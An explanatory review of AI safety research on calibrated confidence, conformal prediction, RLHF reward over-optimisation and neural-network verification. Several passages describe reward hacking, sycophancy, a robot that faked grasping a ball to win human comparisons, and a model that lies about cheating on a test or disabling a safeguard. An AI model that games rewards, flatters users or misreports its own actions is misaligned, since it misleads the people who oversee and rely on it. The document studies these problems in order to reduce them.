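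The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. For a penalty of zero, the researchers modified the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

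This is good evidence that marking schemes can favour or discourage a safeguard, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason models are overconfident, because the researchers didn't train any model under the new scheme.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues did change the training. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model also discuss its uncertainty and state a confidence q, and they subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

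$$a-(q-a)^2$$

Under this reward, the model does best to give its most probable answer along with its honest confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. An absurd answer given with zero confidence incurs no Brier penalty, but its expected reward is also zero. The logarithmic score would not work here, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, which is less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

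The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

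| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

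Rewarding only right answers seems to have produced a model whose stated confidence was close to 100 per cent on every answer. Its calibration error matches its share of wrong answers on both kinds of question, as it would if its stated confidence were always 100 per cent. The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point.

The results on unfamiliar questions matter more for safety but are less impressive. The new reward more than halved the calibration error on these questions, but stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. After training on maths problems, the new reward gave an error of 0.25 and accuracy of 50.9 per cent on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.49 and 52.5 per cent under the ordinary reward. First showing the model written analyses of uncertainty reduced the error further, to 0.18,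 but accuracy fell to 43.8 per cent. On unfamiliar questions, the model also tended to give mutually exclusive answers probabilities that added up to more than 1.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from discussing uncertainty. When the researchers asked the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the discussion. These results come from one fairly small model, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work on the largest models.

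Calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a simple majority vote. But calibration alone is not enough for this. A model that is 70 per cent confident in every attempt and right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to prefer one attempt to another. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, cites evidence that well-calibrated methods often struggle to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

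Zhang and colleagues also argue that a single confidence score for a finished answer is of little use to an agent that takes many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. Some methods therefore carry uncertainty forward from each step to the next, and one gives more weight to the steps that matter most. An agent could use this accumulated uncertainty to decide when to search for more information or ask a person.

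### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves a model's confidence unchanged and produces sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose a developer wants a set of answers that leaves out the right one at most 10 per cent of the time, and has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers that the model did not train on.

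1. For each of the 99 questions, the developer calculates how badly the right answer fits the model's expectations. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n questions and an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

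If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 20 per cent. If the model gives one option 93 per cent, the set contains only that option. If it gives four options 45, 30, 21 and 4 per cent, the set contains the first three.

The right answer to the new question also has a score, which makes 100 in all. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This proves the guarantee even for a poor model, but a poor model makes the sets larger and so less useful.

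The 90 per cent is an average over all questions, so a developer could reach it with sets that are always right on the easy 80 per cent of questions and right only half the time on the rest. It is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 questions, and with a particular choice the true rate could easily be 87 or 93 per cent.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that any order of the 100 questions is equally probable. This assumption fails when the new questions differ systematically from the old ones. If users start asking harder questions, and the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 20 per cent on only 60 per cent of them, the sets will contain the right answer only 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who searches for questions on which the model gives the right answer almost no probability could make the sets miss the right answer nearly every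 time. An agent's own actions can also break the assumption.

Chatbots pose another difficulty because nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) adapts the method to choose which of a model's outputs to trust. People first judge whether each output in a reference set is acceptable. Part of this set is used to train a program to predict their judgments. The rest is used to set a threshold for new outputs, so that on average at most a chosen share of the outputs above it are unacceptable.

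Suppose a developer has 999 reference outputs for setting the threshold and 500 new outputs. At one threshold, 200 of the new outputs score high enough to pass, as do 19 reference outputs that people judged unacceptable. To be cautious, the method adds one more unacceptable reference output that passes, so it estimates that 20 in 1,000 outputs are unacceptable but pass. That would be 10 of the 500 new outputs, or 5 per cent of the 200 that pass. If the target is 5 per cent, the developer can use this threshold and send the other 300 outputs to a person.

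The researchers applied the method to question answering and to reports on medical scans. It also assumes exchangeability, so it is better suited to a hospital whose cases change little from month to month than to a chatbot under attack. Its guarantee is relative to the judgements in the reference set, so if the people who made them overlooked a kind of error, the selected outputs may contain many errors of that kind.

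### Calibration and honesty

Kadavath and colleagues treat calibration as only one part of honesty, along with truthfulness, self-knowledge and not deceiving people. For example, a doctor who correctly believes a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of success but tells the patient 95 per cent is well calibrated but dishonest.

The model that Damani and colleagues trained only for right answers had a milder form of this gap. On familiar questions, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. The probability it had assigned to the words of its answer did better, at 0.72. The model therefore contained information about its errors that its statements left out. Training gave it no reason to report its uncertainty, so this isn't evidence of deception. The information was unreliable, since the same measure scored only 0.52 after training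 on maths.

The test of the four frontier models has the same ambiguity. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have had good internal estimates and answered anyway. More training on calibration would address the first problem, but fixing the second requires getting a model to act on the estimates it already has.

A proper scoring rule can reward honest reports of confidence only on questions with known answers. For other questions, developers often rely on human approval, and Sahoo cites research in which people tended to rate confident-sounding answers more highly whether or not they were right. RLHF could therefore teach a model to sound surer than its internal estimate warrants.

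A model can be well calibrated and still lie occasionally. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence. Ten are deliberate falsehoods, and 90 per cent of the other 990 are right. The model then gets 891 answers right, where perfect calibration would give 900. This error of 0.009 is about what chance alone would produce. If the ten falsehoods concern whether the model cheated on a test or disabled a safeguard, a developer would have to investigate those answers individually.

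## Experiments on training against a learned reward

For tasks without known answers, developers rely on reward models instead of scoring rules. Experiments since 2017 have shown that training against a reward model can achieve a great deal, but that too much of it makes the trained model worse.

### What comparisons can teach

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the model's scores. New clips for comparison came from the agent's latest behaviour.

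Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks, and the contractors saw less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. On some tasks, agents trained on human choices did better than agents trained on the task's real reward. Christiano and colleagues also found that supplying new comparisons stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

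Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers to tens of thousands of requests, most of them from customers. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the request, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

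This is strong evidence that RLHF gives people answers they prefer, but weaker evidence about alignment in a wider sense, because most of the judges came from the group whose preferences had trained the model. In a preliminary check, though, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

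### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality while a model trains would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher.
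2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far the result had drifted from the starting model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio that RLHF usually charges for. With best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

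$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It then shrinks, and at d = 5 the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

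Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise followed bell curves of equal width, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score and would never fall.

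Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift. Penalising the model for drift did not improve the gold score it reached at a given drift, and only stopped the drift sooner, as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

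They also calculated the benefit of the fresh comparisons that Christiano and colleagues had used. If developers divide the same total drift d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by b d ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round and the drifts add up. They did not test this prediction.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly to favour the answers people chose, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

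### Diminishing returns from more data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how over-optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They proved that in a simple model with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

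where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Letting the model drift much further than ln(pM) therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise to new answers, so the formula needed an experimental test.

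Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly in line with √(ln M). If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 per cent. Plain ln M, which also implies steeply diminishing returns, fit the data about as well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.2 per cent for √(ln M), and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when the comparisons were noisy.

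The experiment has two gaps that matter for RLHF. The researchers added comparisons by adding new requests, so they can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied requests. They also selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model instead of training one against the proxies.

### When people choose the wrong answer

A gold model is right by definition, so these experiments leave out every error that people make when they compare answers. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand from the 2017 research that learned to win comparisons by only appearing to grasp a ball. A gold model and its proxies may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person, so the measured curves could be too optimistic.

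Sycophancy is one likely result of human error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists it with excessive length among the faults of over-optimised models, and cites a study by Sharma and co-authors. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons can reward agreement over truth. Suppose a user states a false belief, and annotators compare a correct answer with one that agrees with the user. Three annotators in ten know the facts and always pick the correct answer. The others don't, and pick the agreeable answer 80 per cent of the time. The agreeable answer wins 56 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted reward favours it by ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24.

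Training can turn this small difference into a large one. The model that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer over the correct one increase by a factor of 11. A starting model that gave the correct answer ten times as often as the agreeable one would end up giving the agreeable answer slightly more often than the correct one. This happens even though the reward model reproduces the annotators' choices exactly.

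### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Estimating a reward model's uncertainty could help with a different fault, unreliable scores for unfamiliar answers. An ordinary reward model returns one number whether it was trained on thousands of similar answers or none. Developers can instead train several reward models from different random starting points, or on different samples of the comparisons, and distrust scores on which the models disagree. This is a simple form of the pessimism in Cohen and Hutter's theorems.

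Suppose five reward models each give answer A a score of 4, and give answer B scores of 9, 8, 1, 7 and 0. Ranking the answers by average score favors B, 5 to 4, while ranking them by lowest score favors A, 4 to 0. Another option is to subtract a multiple λ of the variance from the average. The variance is 17.5 for B and zero for A, so A ranks higher if λ is greater than about 0.057.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula:

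$$\tilde r=-c\,\ln\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r_i/c}\right)$$

Here the rᵢ are the n models' scores, and a smaller c means more pessimism. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores but pays more the further the result departs from the original spread. When c is very large the formula gives the average, and when c is close to zero it gives the worst case. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2c. For B, whose scores do not follow one, the results are:

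| c | Full formula | Average minus variance/2c | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29 | 4.13 | B |
| 5 | 3.60 | 3.25 | A |
| 1 | 1.30 | −3.75 | A |

In the last row, the variance rule gives B a lower score than any of the five models did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule for small groups of models, because it is hard to estimate the exact shape of the spread from a handful of scores. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

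Hahami and colleagues' algebra doesn't show that pessimism, which lowers the scores of uncertain answers, is correct. A Bayesian derivation leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, which raises those scores. The argument for pessimism is that training pushes a model toward answers whose rewards are overestimated. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper clarifies what each rule assumes but doesn't show which works best.

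### When reward models share an error

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose annotators tended to favour long answers, and all five models learned this. A padded, useless answer C gets scores of 8, 8, 9, 8 and 8, with an average of 8.2, a worst case of 8 and a variance of only 0.2. It beats A on the average and the worst case, and a variance penalty would have to be extreme to change the result.

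The problem grows as the models become more alike. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement among n models and the variance of the error in their average are

$$s^2(1-\rho)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With five models and ρ = 0, the expected variance between the models' rewards is s², and the error variance of their average is 0.2s². With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.1s² and 0.92s². The variance that should signal an error is then ten times smaller, although the error variance is 4.6 times larger. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same annotators could easily have errors this correlated.

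Two papers from 2023 tested groups of reward models. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and co-authors found that pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and co-authors reached similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but also found that the models in a group can fail in the same way. Relying on the worst case could do worse than taking the average if the group was too small or its members too similar. Both papers found that the method helps, but they disagree about how far it can be trusted.

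A spread of scores can also come from differences in people's preferences or from gaps in what the reward model has learned. Zhang and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate the first from methods that estimate the second. More comparisons can reduce the gaps but not the differences between people. Penalising spread that comes from those differences would steer a chatbot away from answers that divide people, even where the reward model predicts the division accurately. Developers might want that for dangerous requests, but it does not address the unreliable scores, caused by gaps in learning, that lead to over-optimisation.

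### Tests of uncertainty-aware reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, while most papers on this subject try only one. Two use groups of models that share most of their parameters, one randomly switches off parts of a single model, and one calculates a range of plausible values for the model's final layer. The researchers trained reward models with up to 32 billion parameters on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested them on a separate public benchmark.

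Each model gave every answer a score and a range around it. The researchers called a prediction confident when the ranges of the two answers being compared did not overlap. Their main measure rewarded confident predictions that were right and penalised confident ones that were wrong. The final-layer method usually did best, but a group of small add-on networks did better after training on one of the datasets. The choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model.

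The reward models were fairly well calibrated at the two sizes that the researchers examined in detail. The predicted probability that people would prefer an answer was off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The upper and lower limits on that probability had an error below 1 point, but the measure penalises limits only when the true frequency falls outside them, so very wide limits score perfectly. The researchers did not train any language model against these reward models, because they wanted to judge the estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning.

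Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a way to use such estimates during training. They modify a popular method in which a language model writes several answers to one request. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. In their example, a padded answer wrongly receives a score of 20, which raises the average to 9. A good, concise answer with a score of 8 is then 0.15 standard deviations below average, while the padded one is 1.66 above.

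Their reward model uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each score. Training then multiplies each answer's adjustment by

$$\frac{v}{v+u_i}$$

where v is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and uᵢ is the uncertainty in that answer's score, expressed as a variance. If v is 20 and the padded answer has a uᵢ of 180, its adjustment shrinks to a tenth. This removes most of the push towards padding. But the method still compares every score with the ordinary average of 9, so it continues to discourage the good answer.

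Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report only how well the reward model predicts ratings in existing datasets. The improvements in prediction are modest. On the half of the answers where each method was most certain, their model explained 54, 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 53, 77 and 96 per cent for the best rival on each. They leave broader tests of online RLHF to future work, and acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if training moves the language model far from the original data, which is when over-optimisation occurs.

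A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on existing answers and still allow serious over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model is well calibrated except on one answer in 1,000, to which it confidently gives the highest possible score by mistake. This fault would hardly affect the calibration error in a test on 1,000 ordinary answers. But if a developer uses the model to pick the best of 1,000 answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is wrongly given the top score and that such an answer is picked.

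The 2026 studies thus do not show that calibrated reward models help at the scale of deployed systems. The 2023 work on groups of reward models is better evidence that uncertainty estimates can reduce reward hacking, but errors shared by the models in a group remained. Zhang and colleagues note that benchmarks mostly check whether uncertainty estimates are accurate, and rarely whether acting on them improves the outcome. A direct test would train the same large language model with and without the estimates, let both versions drift equally far, and ask people to compare their answers. Those judges would need more time or better information than the original annotators, or they would probably miss the same errors.

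## Experiments on proving facts about neural networks and learned goals

Tests on ordinary inputs can miss a rare fault in a reward model, and a system trained hard against that model may then find it. A proof covers every input in a stated range, so it would not miss a fault there. Researchers can now prove simple facts about some neural networks. They have also tried to give guarantees about goals that a system has learned from people.

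### How a verifier works

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if that is positive and returns zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose we want to prove that y is always below 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit through the network. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The bound is sound but too loose, because it allows both units to give 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), such methods can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating in this way, but they work well in practice.

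Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is below zero, the first unit gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to 1 for every x, so y is at most 1. This works because both bounds are expressed in terms of the same input. The best verifiers today pass linear bounds like these from layer to layer. Where the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases.

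Splitting can take a very long time, because n units may need 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest networks. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is zero exactly when at least one of them is 1. With one such unit for each condition in the puzzle, the units' outputs add up to zero exactly when the inputs solve it. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. As with Yao's hardness result, a particular network may be much easier.

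### Aircraft collision avoidance

The founding test case for this work is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and advises whether to turn. Earlier verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

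Katz and colleagues avoided most of the splitting by postponing it. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, their algorithm first ignores the ReLUs and solves the linear part of the problem. The bounds it finds along the way often show that a unit is always on or always off. In the small network above, if x is between 0.2 and 1, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so neither needs splitting.

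Researchers proved that a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft always report the aircraft clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. These proofs are useful, but they cover only the networks' advice, and a faulty sensor could still cause a collision.

Verification tools have since become much faster on the same networks. The standard set now has 186 questions, each about whether one network has one property. Some originally took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the prototype networks do not have every property on the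 list.

### What the best verifiers can prove

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, which had 24 sets of questions in its main track. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 sets a year earlier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Here are its results on six of the sets:

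| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for variations of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after tiny changes to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
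| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these properties are forms of robustness. For a given image, the verifier has to prove that changing each pixel by up to, say, one brightness level can't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is right, or that the network is robust on other images.

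The results for VGG16 show that size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Some of its 18 questions let only one pixel vary, and such small changes probably leave most of the network's units fixed. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16 but were much harder to verify. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The ones in this set had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them further to make verification possible.

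Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers. That figure deserves caution because the designers of this set had removed nearly every question with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly approved everything would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this somewhat reduces their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test images, the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels would not alter the classification. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels classified 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. Across six networks of this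 kind, 5 per cent of 60,000 verification questions remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even the winner did so once. One entrant, Agate, accounted for 955 of these failures, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Another, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after a search fails to find a violation, which its developer acknowledges is not sound.

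Some of the questions are meant to catch such errors. One set encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and another contains counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. A stronger remedy would be to make each verifier write out its proof for a separate program to check, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

Even a bug-free verifier may analyse a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verifiers treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In borderline cases, a different software version or processor could change the answer. The organisers therefore fixed the software that judged counterexamples, which made the results repeatable but did not remove the mismatch.

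Coding agents may speed up the development of these tools. Claude Code, working with two researchers at Stony Brook University, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions and gave no wrong answers. A few years ago, building a verifier of that quality would have taken a specialist team.

### The distance to language models

The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbot developers. One detects when a user asks whether she is talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 units. A larger language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers of the set reduced to 30. They generated misspellings, changes of wording and paraphrases of each sentence, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier then had to show that the classifier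 gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

The box only approximates the meaning of a sentence. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate may fall outside it, so a proof does not cover every way of asking the question. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that no sentence produces. The proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which could put a sentence in the wrong place.

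Qwen3-8B, the model in the sycophancy experiment described earlier, is small by current standards, but it has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers in the table and nearly 60 times as many as VGG16.

Faster computers would help less with the difference in the kind of property. Every property in the table is a condition on a network's outputs for inputs in a defined region. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for "does not deceive the user". A chatbot also runs its network once per token, with each new token added to the input for the next run, so a property of a whole answer may involve hundreds of runs.

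### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs only to run a network, not to analyse its weights, so it works on much larger ones. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its best-known form in 2019. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the original network picks most often. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network picks "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. The new classifier then answers "cat" for every image within a distance

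$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ at 0.5 and p at 90 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. The attack works best if the network's boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and perpendicular to the cloud's path. The share of copies on the "cat" side then falls to one half when d reaches 1.28σ. With any other boundary, the attacker has to move the cloud further.

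Nobody can test all possible noisy copies, so p has to be estimated from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. If the network classifies all of 1,000 copies as "cat", we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it does the same for all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9. At this confidence level, at most one attempt in 1,000 on average will produce a false guarantee.

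On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and his co-authors classified 49 per cent of test images correctly with a guarantee that changes of up to 0.5 would not alter the answer. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, would move each value by only a third of a brightness level. The method is also hard to apply to language, because one cannot add a small amount of noise to a word. Researchers have to use other changes, such as deleting words, and the guarantee then covers only changes of that kind.

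### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Another way to verify a larger network is to understand how it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedure that training has built into a network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and co-authors used an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. They studied small one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

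Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, and a brute-force proof of the model's accuracy runs the model on every one. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the model works, for example that it attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers. It can then calculate how much the smaller numbers could disturb the output, and count the lists on which the disturbance could not change the answer. This gives a lower bound on accuracy with far less computation.

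*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. If the explanation misses part of what the network does, the verifier has to assume the worst about that part, so a poor explanation makes the bound weaker but not false. The strength of the bound is therefore also a test of the explanation, and interpretability research has few other objective ways to grade explanations.

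The main obstacle was that small errors with no visible pattern added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can shift an output by up to 0.01. If the effects are independent, they will usually partly cancel, leaving a total of 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output in the same direction, for a total of 1. In a large network, this allowance could far exceed the quantity the proof is meant to bound. Gross and his co-authors suggest accepting guarantees about the typical case instead, much as ARC does when it presumes independence.

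Two later papers, by Wu and co-authors in 2024 and Jaburi and co-authors in 2025, use the same method. The original experiment offers preliminary evidence that understanding a network can shorten proofs about it. But its transformers lacked the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of a language model, and its task had a correct answer that is easy to specify.

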